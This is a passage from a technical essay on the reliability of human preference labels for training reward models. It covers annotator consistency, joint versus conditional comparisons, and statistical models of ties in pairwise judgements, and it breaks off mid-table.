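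The experiment therefore tells us more about memory and explanations than about how stable preferences are. It gives developers a reason to distrust the explanations that annotators write after choosing. To learn about the choices, Wu would have had to show both responses again later, including pairs without a swap for comparison. (Wu also studied how wrong labels affect reward models, which a later section covers.)

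### Asking people to choose again

When ten participants chose again in the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.

A language model had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially, so the changes are unlikely to come from near-identical responses. But with 75 comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the ten people may not be typical.

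A repeat rate of 68% also fits two very different explanations. People might have firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%, repeating half of those choices by chance (0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68). This is close to Converse's view. Or they might have a weak preference in every comparison and choose the preferred response 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

Asking a second time can't separate these explanations, but asking ten times can:

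| Explanation | Same answer twice | Same answer ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Firm in 36% of comparisons, guessing in the rest | 68% | 36% |
| An 80% leaning in every comparison | 68% | 11% |

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people saw the same six choices twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers varied the patients' positions and the order of the details.

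On three choices where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own more common answer at least 99% of the time. On three close calls, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. The repeat rate is lower, since someone who picks one patient 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Allowing for differences between people, the average repeat rate was probably about 80%.

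On the close calls, individuals ranged from 50%, which is chance level, to 100%. Neither explanation fits everyone, so a developer shouldn't assume that a changed answer means there was no preference.

### Carelessness or a close call

A developer might instead blame the annotator for inconsistent labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators by repeating questions, assuming that fully committed annotators will give the same labels again.

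Boerstler and colleagues' results suggest that it can be unfair to blame carelessness when people change their answers, because the changes look more like the result of difficult decisions. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one close choice. Their answers were also less stable when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

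### How unstable answers limit agreement

Annotators who answer the same question inconsistently will also disagree with each other, even if their preferences are the same. If two annotators each independently pick A 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, which is also how often each repeats their own answer. If their preferences differ, they agree with each other less often than they repeat their own answers, on average.

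If annotators' random errors are independent, they can't, on average, agree with each other more often than they would repeat their own answers. Suppose one annotator picks A with probability p and another with probability q. Both pick A with probability pq, which is never more than (p² + q²)/2, the average of their probabilities of picking A twice. The same is true of B and of ties. The annotators for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, so they would probably have repeated their own answers at least that often.

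Low agreement can therefore make people's tastes look more different than they are. Suppose two annotators each pick their favourite 80% of the time, and have the same favourite in three-quarters of the pairs. They would agree on 68% of the pairs where they share a favourite and on 32% of the rest, or 59% overall. If they always picked their favourite, they would agree on 75%.

People who repeat their own judgements consistently can still disagree with each other, because they may be using stable but different standards. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people mostly repeated their own similarity scores, but agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.33 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity in form.

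### Weak preferences are still preferences

Defenders of the usual training methods can accept that people's choices vary. The Bradley-Terry model is a random-utility model, which treats every choice as partly random. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, the model scores A 1.1 points higher than B, which represents a weak preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices is often reasonable. But they object that random-utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from an answer that depends on wording or order.

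The first case seems less serious for training. If annotators guess at random, a reward model with enough data will learn to give the two responses equal scores. The guesses waste money and slow down learning, but don't favour either response.

The second case is a bigger problem. A model trained on the gambling student's choices would rank Bet B higher, while one trained on the student's prices would rank Bet A higher. More data in either format would only make the model more confident in its ranking. Developers can cancel some effects by randomising details such as which response appears on the left, but they usually ask every annotator the question in the same format.

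### Clear differences and close calls

Another reply is that people answer consistently when one response is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this too, and say that many training comparisons probably include a clearly better response. They are concerned with the value judgements that developers increasingly ask for, such as whether a response is politically neutral, harmful or emotionally supportive.

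The kidney study suggests that the stability of people's choices depends more on difficulty than on subject. All six choices were moral decisions about life and death, but people were almost perfectly stable on the three clear ones. This gives developers more reason to worry about close calls on ordinary questions than about value-laden questions with obvious answers. Close calls may be common, because two responses from the same model are often similar in quality.

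### Whether the noise averages out

A third reply is that individual errors cancel when a developer collects enough answers. This works if the errors are independent. If each annotator picks the better response 80% of the time, the majority of five annotators picks it 94% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer that some errors point in the same direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, so adding more of them would not bring the average back up. This gap may partly reflect how the researchers measured consistency. Someone who scores nearly every prompt on a theme close to 100 has little room to vary, so they tend to look both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

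Chen and colleagues' analysis offers some support for averaging. Their model, trained on other people's PRISM scores, correctly predicted which of two responses a new person would score higher in 65.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, so the scores can't all be random. People also differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they rewarded longer responses.

But the researchers could barely measure any one person's tastes. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as length, separately for each half of that person's conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Pooling many people's answers can show what people generally reward, even if each person's few answers reveal little, but it can't show whether they would reward the same things if the question were different.

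A developer could test whether the question creates the preference by repeating some comparisons in the same format and others in a new one. If people made the same choice 68% of the time when the format stayed the same but only 58% of the time when it changed, the gap would be evidence that the format had changed their preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 annotation job would add only $250.

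## Whether people answer more consistently in one format

The study in which Bansal and colleagues proposed joint comparisons appears to be the only substantial one in which people compared language-model responses both conditionally and jointly. Annotators agreed somewhat more often in conditional comparisons, but the gap was clear for only one of the two kinds of material, and the pairs of responses differed between the two formats.

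### How the study worked

Bansal and colleagues took prompts from two existing datasets with two responses to each prompt. In TL;DR, each prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are summaries of it. Anthropic-Helpful contains open-ended questions, such as how to attract more hummingbirds to a yard.

For the joint comparisons, the researchers picked one of the two responses to each prompt at random and matched it with a response to another prompt from the same dataset. Someone judging summaries, for example, saw two Reddit posts with one summary each.

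The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test. They made 2,000 comparisons for a total of $720, with two people judging each one. The instructions were to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and then to follow their own preference. They could also answer that the two responses were equally good or bad.

GPT-3.5 labelled about 50,000 comparisons for $100. It had no "equal" option, so the researchers asked it about every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. If its choice changed, they recorded a tie.

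One of their examples involves these four responses:

| Prompt | Response that won the conditional comparison | Response that lost |
|---|---|---|
| A dog keeps scratching but has no fleas. What else could be the cause? | Fleas are the likeliest cause, but there are many others, so see a vet | His skin may be dry, so try a bath |
| Do you have any good chili recipes? | Happy to suggest some, but what kind of chili do you want? | No, I have no experience of cooking |

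In the joint comparison, an annotator saw the two losing responses and preferred the advice about dry skin, because it answered the question and the reply about chili didn't. Most people would probably agree. The conditional comparison about the dog seems less clear. The annotator praised the winning response for giving possible causes, but it names only fleas, which the owner had already ruled out.

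### Agreement between annotators

| Material | Conditional | Joint | Difference (points) | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69.0% | 62.0% | 7.0 | 1 to 13 |
| Dialogues | 70.1% | 68.8% | 1.3 | −4 to 7 |
| Average | 69.6% | 65.4% | 4.2 | 0 to 8 |

The ranges are estimates that assume the researchers divided the 2,000 comparisons equally, with 500 for each combination of format and dataset. On that assumption, the difference for summaries is probably real, while the difference for dialogues could easily be due to chance.

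There may have been fewer comparisons. The 2,000 might count individual answers, which would mean 1,000 comparisons judged twice, and the March 2024 version of the paper also mentions 1,000 human annotations. With 250 comparisons in each group, the range for summaries would be −1 to 15, so even that difference could be due to chance.

The text of the published version gives an average of 68% for joint comparisons, but the figures in its table average 65.4%. The 68% seems to be left over from the March 2024 version, where agreement on joint comparisons of dialogues was 74.8%. Averaging that with the table's other figure, 62%, gives 68.4%. The researchers evidently changed the dialogue figure to 68.8% without updating the text, and they don't explain the change in the published analysis.

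For dialogues, people agreed more often in joint comparisons than in conditional ones in the earlier version (74.8% against 70.1%), but slightly less often in the published version.

The percentages also aren't raw agreement. When one annotator picked a response and the other answered "equal", the researchers counted half a point. If two annotators guess and each answers "equal" a share t of the time, their expected score is

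(1 + t²)/2

With no ties this is 50%, and with 20% ties it is still only 52%, so ties have little effect on the score that guessing would produce. If 20% of answers were "equal" in both formats, correcting for chance as kappa does would give:

| Material | Conditional | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Dialogues | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The earlier illustration treated the 62% as raw agreement, and its kappa of 0.43 is about twice the corrected figure for joint comparisons of summaries.

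One likely reason for the lower agreement on summaries is the amount of reading. To judge a summary properly, an annotator has to read the post. A conditional comparison involves reading one post and two summaries, while a joint comparison adds a second post. The questions in Anthropic-Helpful are usually much shorter than these posts, so a second prompt adds less reading.

Low pay may have made this worse. If each comparison needed two answers, the researchers spent about 18 cents per answer. The annotators in *HREF* (2024), a study of conditional comparisons, earned $16 an hour and took an average of three minutes per answer, or 80 cents per answer. At that hourly rate, 18 cents would pay for about 40 seconds, which is little time to read two Reddit posts and two summaries. If workers skimmed the posts, better-paid annotators might show a smaller gap between the formats.

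The lower agreement on summaries is also evidence against Sun and colleagues' assumption that annotators are equally sharp in both formats, because under their theory joint comparisons should be easier on average. If the responses typically differed in quality by the same amount in both formats, a fall from 69% to 62% would mean that sharpness fell by roughly a third. If the joint pairs differed more, sharpness would have fallen further.

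GPT-3.5's agreement with people followed a similar pattern. For summaries, it was 63% in conditional comparisons and 60% in joint ones, and for dialogues it was 72% and 71%. These differences are well within sampling error. The researchers revised the 72% figure too. It was 62% in the March 2024 version, which made joint comparisons of dialogues look much better.

All these levels of agreement are typical for this kind of work. In *HREF*, agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. That range is about twice as large as the difference between formats for summaries.

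### Ties

Bansal and colleagues found that when two responses had both won or both lost their conditional comparisons, annotators comparing them jointly picked one in 71% of cases and called a tie in the rest. The researchers see this as evidence that joint comparisons reveal preferences that conditional comparisons miss. In the example above, the conditional comparisons show that both responses lost, but not which is better.

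The 71% is an average of four results, two from people and two from GPT-3.5. In the March 2024 version, people picked one response in 73.8% and 77.9% of cases in the two datasets, so their tie rate averaged about 24%. For the overall average to be 71%, GPT-3.5's tie rate must have averaged about 34%.

Even the 24% doesn't measure how often people answered "equal". The researchers combined each pair of annotators' answers into one label, and apparently counted ties from these labels. If one annotator picked a response and the other answered "equal", the label was that response. If they picked opposite responses, the label was a tie, even if both had strong preferences.

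Very different sets of answers could lie behind the same published figures. Here are two possibilities for 100 joint comparisons of summaries:

| Answers from the two annotators | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the same response | 48 | 28 |
| One picks a response, the other says "equal" | 28 | 48 |
| Both say "equal" | 0 | 10 |
| They pick opposite responses | 24 | 14 |
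| **Agreement score** | **62%** | **62%** |
| **Combined tie rate** | **24%** | **24%** |
| **Share of individual answers that are "equal"** | **14%** | **34%** |

In the first case, all the ties come from people disagreeing, never from people agreeing that two responses are equal. In the second, people answer "equal" more than twice as often.

The researchers don't report how often people called a tie in conditional comparisons, so we can't tell whether joint comparisons made them more or less decisive. The tie rate was 4.9% in *HREF*, 8.5% in Stureborg and colleagues' study, and 18% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. These rates are all below 24%, but they are based on individual answers about other material, and disagreements weren't counted as ties in any of them.

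For GPT-3.5, we can compare the two formats. The researchers list how many comparisons they started with and how many remained after removing ties:

| Material | Comparisons in each format | Conditional left | Joint left | Conditional tie rate | Joint tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 11,800 | 7,200 | 7,700 | 39% | 35% |
| Dialogues | 12,800 | 9,400 | 8,500 | 27% | 34% |

A tie here means that GPT-3.5 changed its choice when the order changed, so these figures measure how consistently it chose rather than how often it found two responses equally good. A model that chose at random would change its answer half the time. GPT-3.5 was slightly more consistent in joint comparisons for summaries, but less consistent for dialogues. With this many comparisons, chance can't explain either difference.

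People's agreement fell most on joint comparisons of summaries, where GPT-3.5's consistency improved. A format that suits a model may therefore not suit people. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may be much less sensitive to order.

### Earlier losers that beat earlier winners

The researchers also looked at joint comparisons between the winner of one conditional comparison and the loser of another. To their surprise, annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people's and models' views of a response depend on the context of the comparison.

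Excluding ties, the earlier loser won about 26% of the time (19 out of 72). These figures again combine answers from people and GPT-3.5. The March 2024 version reports reversal rates of 22.2% and 21.4% for people in the two datasets. If people also called ties in about 24% of these comparisons, the earlier loser won about 29% of those where they picked a winner.

But a consistent judge can also produce a reversal. In the earlier example, the two lists of fruit, A and B, scored 0.9 and 0.7, and the two beach responses, E and D, scored 0.4 and 0.2. B loses to A and E beats D, but B should beat E in a joint comparison because it has the higher score. A judge who always picks the response with the higher score would produce this reversal every time.

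We can work out how often this happens by chance. Imagine a perfectly consistent judge and four responses with independent quality scores from the same distribution. Two answer one prompt, and two answer another. Call the winner and loser of the first pair W₁ and L₁, and those of the second pair W₂ and L₂. Since each winner must rank above its own loser, only six orders are possible, and all six are equally likely:

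| Order from best to worst | Does L₁ beat W₂? |
|---|---|
| W₁, L₁, W₂, L₂ | Yes |
| W₁, W₂, L₁, L₂ | No |
| W₁, W₂, L₂, L₁ | No |
| W₂, W₁, L₁, L₂ | No |
| W₂, W₁, L₂, L₁ | No |
| W₂, L₂, W₁, L₁ | No |

The loser of the first pair beats the winner of the second in one case out of six (17%), whatever the distribution of quality, as long as there are no exact ties. So the observed 26% should be compared with 17%, not zero. If the conditional results were unrelated to the joint ones, the figure would be 50%.

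Reversals become more common when some prompts tend to get better responses than others. Suppose quality follows a bell curve both between and within prompts, and a share ρ of its variation lies between prompts. The chance of a reversal is then

P = 1/2 − (2/π) · arcsin(½√(1 − ρ))

When ρ = 0, the arcsine term is arcsin(½) = π/6, so P = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before. As ρ approaches 1, P approaches 1/2, because the joint comparison then depends almost entirely on which prompt got better responses.

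| Share of variation between prompts | Reversals by a perfectly consistent judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 26% | 22% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 81% | 36% |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the 26% figure for HelpSteer, and the 81% is Landesberg's figure for Chatbot Arena. The corrected range for HelpSteer, 32% to 55%, would give a reversal rate of 23% to 28%. Nobody seems to have measured the share for the two datasets Bansal and colleagues used, but it would need to be about 48% to explain a 26% reversal rate without any inconsistency.

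### The effect of ties and random errors

The calculation leaves out ties, and including them makes perfect consistency a less convincing explanation. Suppose the judge calls a tie whenever two responses are close in quality, and this happens in 29% of randomly chosen joint comparisons. A decisive reversal then requires clear gaps between W₁ and L₁, between L₁ and W₂, and between W₂ and L₂. With no difference between prompts, only about 4% of decisive answers would be reversals. Even if half the variation lay between prompts, about 12% would be.

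This judge would also call fewer ties when an earlier winner met an earlier loser, because those two responses usually differ more in quality. But in the study, the tie rate was 28% for these pairs and 29% for the others. So a perfectly consistent judge who uses ties only for close calls doesn't fit the results well.

Random errors are a simpler explanation. An annotator's mistake in either the conditional or the joint comparison can create a reversal. Suppose the prompts don't differ in typical quality and nobody calls a tie, but annotators' impressions vary randomly each time they look at a pair. If they repeat their own answers 76% of the time, about 26% of their answers would be reversals. At the 68% repeat rate of the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 33% would be reversals.

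Annotators in the new study may have been more or less consistent than those ten people, and combining two people's answers removes some errors. But ordinary errors of roughly this size could produce all the reversals, even if both formats measured the same preferences equally well. Differences between prompts would add more reversals.

The reversals therefore neither show nor rule out that joint comparisons change people's preferences. Someone might care about tone when two responses contain the same facts, but only about accuracy when the responses are on different subjects. This may have happened in some cases, since Bansal and colleagues note that annotators explained some joint choices by accuracy, which they hadn't stressed in their conditional choices. But a few examples can't show how often this happens, and people don't always explain their choices reliably.

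Detecting a change in preference requires results that can't all be true on a single scale of quality. W₁ had beaten L₁, so if L₁ beats W₂ and W₂ beats W₁, the results form a cycle and conflict. L₁ beating W₂ isn't enough on its own, because nobody compared L₁ with L₂ or W₁ with W₂. The study compared each chosen response with one response to another prompt, so its design wasn't suited to finding such cycles.

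### Dissimilar prompts and the choice of workers

Bansal and colleagues point out that some joint comparisons may be too difficult to be useful. They give the example of comparing a response about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. A good response to the first request is helpful, while a good response to the second may be a refusal. An annotator who values helpfulness most may favour the recipe however good the refusal is, and one who worries most about harm may do the opposite.

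They suggest taking the similarity of prompts into account when choosing what to compare. Similarity could also affect agreement. The TL;DR prompts all ask for the same thing, so people never had to compare a recipe with a refusal, yet that is where agreement fell. Sharing a type of task evidently didn't make joint comparisons as easy as conditional ones, perhaps because the posts still differed and took time to read.

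Most of the workers came from the United States or Canada, and the researchers warn that their preferences don't represent those of people elsewhere. A more varied group would probably agree less in both formats, and the gap between the formats could be larger or smaller. It might be larger because people from different countries may also differ in which subjects they know or care about, and a reaction to the subject cancels out only in conditional comparisons.

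### Later studies

Later research on comparing responses across prompts has mostly relied on models or on ratings. For example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested reward models against human ratings. One of the models, WildReward-8B, had been trained on signs of user satisfaction in real conversations to make its scores comparable between prompts. The responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, about the same as those selected by the other reward models. This work does not show how consistently people make joint comparisons.

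The nearest human evidence comes from image captions. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, people agreed slightly more often when comparing two captioned images (95%) than when comparing two captions for one image (90%). This is the opposite of the result for Reddit summaries. But the study was very small, and many of the captioned images differed widely in quality. People can also take in an image at a glance, so looking at a second one takes little extra time.

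These results suggest that agreement depends more on the extra work of understanding a second prompt than on whether the prompts differ. Agreement fell when the second prompt was a Reddit post, barely changed when it was a short question, and rose slightly when it was an image. But this pattern comes from only two studies, and other differences between the tasks could explain it.

### A more conclusive design

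A better study would use the same responses in both formats. A researcher could take two prompts with two responses each and have people make all six comparisons, two conditional and four joint. Every response would then appear in both formats, so neither format could benefit from having better or clearer responses.

Any three of the four responses include two that share a prompt, so comparing every pair among the three takes one conditional comparison and two joint ones. If the three choices form a cycle, either the formats conflict or someone has made an error. To distinguish conflict from error, the researcher could also look for cycles among three responses to the same prompt and among responses to three different prompts. If the responses were equally far apart in quality and mixing the formats still produced more cycles than either format alone, this would be good evidence that the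 format had changed people's preferences.

The study would also need several other features:

- **A separate measure of quality.** A different group of people could score every response, with enough scores per response to average out most errors. The researcher could then compare the formats on pairs that are equally far apart, and estimate annotator sharpness for each format.
- **The same annotators in both formats.** Half could start with conditional comparisons and half with joint ones, so that practice doesn't favour either format.
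- **Repeated comparisons.** Annotators could judge some pairs again after a few days, with the order swapped, to separate unsteady answers from stable differences between people.
- **Individual answers.** The researcher should publish each person's choice, including "equal", instead of combining two answers into one label.
- **Prompts that vary in length and similarity.** Some joint comparisons could use near-identical prompts, some could use different prompts of the same type, and others could use unrelated prompts.
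- **A precise question.** Half the annotators could choose the response that leaves its user better off, and half the one that comes closer to the best possible answer to its prompt.

Recording how people read would help explain any difference between the formats. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who reread material were more likely to agree with each other, while those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree. The researchers interpret this switching as indecision. If joint comparisons made people switch more often, even when one response was much better than the other, that would suggest the format itself was making the choice harder.

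The number of comparisons needed is manageable. Suppose true agreement is 70% in one format and 65% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.70 · 0.30 + 0.65 · 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

comparisons in each format, with two people judging each one. About 700 sets of four responses would provide 1,400 conditional and 2,800 joint comparisons. The researcher might want somewhat more, because comparisons within a set share responses and are not fully independent.

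Collecting 4,200 comparisons would cost about $1,500 at the price Bansal and colleagues paid, or about $6,700 at the hourly pay and reading time in *HREF*, before adding the repeats and the separate quality scores. Detecting a difference of only two or three points would require several times as many comparisons, but a difference that small would probably matter less to a developer than the choice of annotators or their reading time.

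## What ties and decisive answers tell

Annotators read as much to call a tie as to pick a winner, but many developers discard ties as wasted labels. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 models. When Meta trained them with DPO, it kept only pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar responses.

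Others treat a tie as a measurement because it suggests that the two responses are close in quality. The statisticians Rao and Kupper took this view in 1967, arguing that a model without ties leaves out some of the information in people's answers. Both views are right about some ties, and which one applies depends largely on why the annotator called the tie and what the developer wants to learn from it.

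### Reasons for calling a tie

| Reason | Example | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Both are equally good | Two correct lists of four fruits | The scores should be close and high |
| Both are equally bad | "Banana" and "cherry", when the prompt asks for four fruits | The scores should be close and low |
| They are hard to compare | One reply is more accurate, the other is kinder | The annotator values both qualities |
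| The annotator didn't try | They skipped the second response | Nothing about the responses |

In a conditional comparison, "equally good" and "equally bad" have the same effect on training, because only the difference between the scores matters. But they mean different things to a developer who wants to select good responses across prompts.

To tell whether two responses are equally good or hard to compare, a researcher could improve one of them and ask the annotator to choose again. If the responses were about equal, a clear improvement should usually break the tie. If the annotator still can't choose, they probably don't know how to weigh the responses' different qualities against each other.

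Forms often combine several reasons for a tie under one label. A prompt for model judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the same answer, "D", for outputs that are equally good and for cases where the judge can't decide.

Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "tie" in 18.7% of them and "both are bad" in 17.0%.

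About 1.26 million of these votes compared two models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely changed and the share of votes for a winner fell. When people picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start, so they could apparently still tell the answers apart but had become harder to satisfy. If Arena had combined "tie" and "both are bad" into one button, a researcher might have seen the rising tie rate and concluded instead that the models were becoming more alike.

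The tie rate also depends on the question. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had 15 annotators judge 2,205 pairs of responses on five qualities:

| Which response... | Ties |
|---|---|
| is less harmful? | 94.6% |
| is more truthful? | 72.4% |
| completes the user's request? | 42.7% |
| is more human-like? | 38.4% |
| is best overall? | 13.8% |

At least 58% of the pairs must therefore have tied on truthfulness but not overall. In 10.2% of all pairs, which may overlap with these, annotators preferred one response on one quality and the other on a different quality. This 10.2% contains the pairs where an overall tie might mean "hard to compare".

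How annotators use the tie option probably matters too. When asked which response was more human-like, they chose a tie from 2.5% of the time in Hindi to 95.1% in French, although the prompts in both languages were translated from the same English ones. Models may write less natural Hindi, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since only 15 annotators covered all seven languages.

### Forcing a choice

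Without a tie button, annotators have to pick a winner even when they see no difference. Suppose a share t of the pairs is truly even, and annotators agree about all the others. On the even pairs, two annotators will pick the same response half the time, so

agreement = (1 − t) + t/2 = 1 − t/2

If 29% of pairs are evenly matched, agreement can't exceed 85.5% and kappa can't exceed 0.71, even with perfect annotators. The same limits apply to repeat consistency.

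Forced choices also make it hard to tell why annotators disagree. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, 60% of the pairs may be evenly matched, with both annotators guessing on those. Or no pairs may be evenly matched, and the annotators may have firm, opposite preferences on 30%. A tie button or a repeat test can help distinguish these cases.

Adding a tie button can lower raw agreement without making anyone less consistent, because it gives people a new way to disagree. Suppose two annotators would rank all the responses identically, but one calls a tie on 5% of pairs and the other on 25%. They can agree on at most 80% of pairs. Without the tie button, they would agree on about 88%, even if they both guessed on all of the closest 25%.

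Undecided annotators who guess at random favour neither response, but if they tend to pick the longer response or the one they see first, a reward model can learn that habit as if it were a preference. When Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators picked a winner, they chose response A 58% to 64% of the time on every quality except safety. This could reflect a habit of picking the first response, or better models' responses may have appeared first more often.

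### Where ties occur

If ties measure closeness, they should be more common between models of similar strength. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found this pattern in Chatbot Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for close pairs, where the stronger model won at most 60% of decisive votes. Across all the pairs, the tie rate correlated at −0.575 with the winning margin.

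These results support the view that ties are measurements, but the 21.1% probably comes from very few pairs, since only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis were this close.

Chatbot Arena's tie rate also varies with the sample and the counting method. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, report 29.4% for one released set of conversations. A tie rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether it includes "both are bad" votes.

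A strong model and a weak one can also give equally good responses, for example when asked to name the capital of France. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict ties better than the closeness of the models' ratings does.

The researchers also tested rating systems like those used in chess, where a draw usually moves the two players' ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved prediction accuracy by a relative 1% to 3%, even though the outcomes to be predicted included draws. So a tie can be an accurate judgement of two responses and still be poor evidence of how the two models compare.

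### The effect of dropping ties

Lee drops ties when measuring how strongly people prefer one model to another. Suppose 48 people prefer the first model, 32 prefer the second and 20 call a tie. Without the ties, the first model wins 60% of votes, which is 10 points above an even split. If each tie counts as half a vote for each model, the first model wins 58%, which is 8 points above.

In Lee's data, counting ties as half votes reduced the margin at the 10th percentile, where models are close, from 13.3 to 10.5 points. This raised the estimated number of judgements needed to detect the difference from 186 to 300. Counting all ties against one model reduced the margin to 9.3 points and raised the estimate to 385.

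But these figures exaggerate the cost of keeping ties. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, Lee's formula is

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the margin as a fraction. (Lee's published counts are about a quarter higher than this formula gives, but they rise in the same proportion.) In the example, a margin of 0.10 requires 263 decisive votes, and a margin of 0.08 seems to require 411 votes.

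With 20% ties, however, a researcher has to collect 329 votes to get 263 decisive ones. The figure of 411 for counting ties as half votes is too high, because the formula treats every vote as a full win or loss, and half votes vary less. Correcting for this also gives 329. A researcher who wants to know which model is better therefore needs the same number of votes whether they drop ties or count them as half votes. This supports the view that ties are wasted labels, but only for that purpose.

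Rankings can also be fairly reliable when many comparisons end in ties. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) simulated comparisons between five models and randomly turned some results into ties. When half the outcomes were ties, the ranking from comparisons still had a correlation of 0.8 with a ranking based on average scores. Real ties, by contrast, are most common between closely matched models, which are the hardest to rank.

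Ties are more useful for measuring how large a difference is. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, A wins 60% of decisive answers. A also wins 60% if 24 people prefer A, 16 prefer B and 60 call a tie, but A and B are probably much closer in the second case.

### Two formulas that allow ties

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model use this information. As before, responses A and B have scores a and b. Rao and Kupper's formula gives

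P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + θe^b)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^a e^b / [(e^a + θe^b)(e^b + θe^a)]

In this model, people notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold α on the score scale, where θ = e^α. If A and B have scores a and b, the probability that A wins is the logistic function of a − b − α. When θ = 1, the threshold is zero and nobody calls a tie.

Davidson's formula, from 1970, gives

P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + ν√(e^a e^b))

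P(tie) = ν√(e^a e^b) / (e^a + e^b + ν√(e^a e^b))

Here ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 0 means there are none. Davidson wanted A's wins divided by B's wins to equal e^(a − b), as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many ties there are. (Chen, Yang and colleagues write 2ν instead of ν, so their values are half as large.)

Suppose two responses have equal scores and people call a tie 29% of the time. Rao and Kupper's formula simplifies to

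(θ − 1) / (θ + 1) = 0.29, so θ = 1.29/0.71 ≈ 1.82

which is a threshold of about 0.60. Davidson's formula simplifies to

ν / (2 + ν) = 0.29, so ν = 0.58/0.71 ≈ 0.82

With these values, the two formulas make the same predictions for equal responses but different ones as the responses move apart:

| Score difference (a − b) | A wins, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Rao-Kupper | A wins, Davidson | Tie, Davidson |
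|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 29% |
| 1 | 60% | 23% | 54% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 13% | 70% | 21% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 81% | 15% |

Whether it's safe to discard ties depends partly on which formula fits people's answers better. If the answers follow Davidson's, a developer can drop the ties, fit a Bradley-Terry model to the rest and still get the right score differences. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, the same procedure will make a true difference of 1 look like 1.27. The responses will be in the right order, but preferences will look stronger than they are. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias that comes from using the wrong model and proposes a correction, but it had no preference data in which people had labelled ties.

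Both formulas treat a tie as a sign that two responses are close. An annotator who calls a tie without reading, or because they can't weigh accuracy against kindness, will therefore make the responses look more similar than they are. In their basic form, the formulas also assume that every annotator is equally ready to call a tie.

### Training on ties

Ordinary DPO has no label for ties, so a developer who includes a tied pair has to label one response as better. Training then makes that response more probable relative to the other, even if the model already scores them equally.

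The developer can use the negative logarithm of P(tie), from either formula above, as the loss for a tied pair. With θ = 1.82, this loss is 1.24 when the two scores are equal and 2.06 when they differ by 2, so training pulls the scores together. Training still pushes the scores apart for pairs with a winner.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tried both formulas in DPO, with parameters that made equally good responses tie half the time. They used one model to translate Chinese and French into English, and another to summarise Reddit posts.

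For the translation tests, the researchers used the model to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. For each post in the summary tests, the tie was the pair of summaries that an earlier DPO model scored most similarly, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs.

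Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse at nearly every distance from the baseline model. With the new formulas, models trained with ties performed about as well as ordinary DPO without ties and stayed closer to the baseline.

The researchers also tested whether the Chinese translation models could tell new clear pairs from new tied ones, using Rao and Kupper's formula to classify them:

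| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
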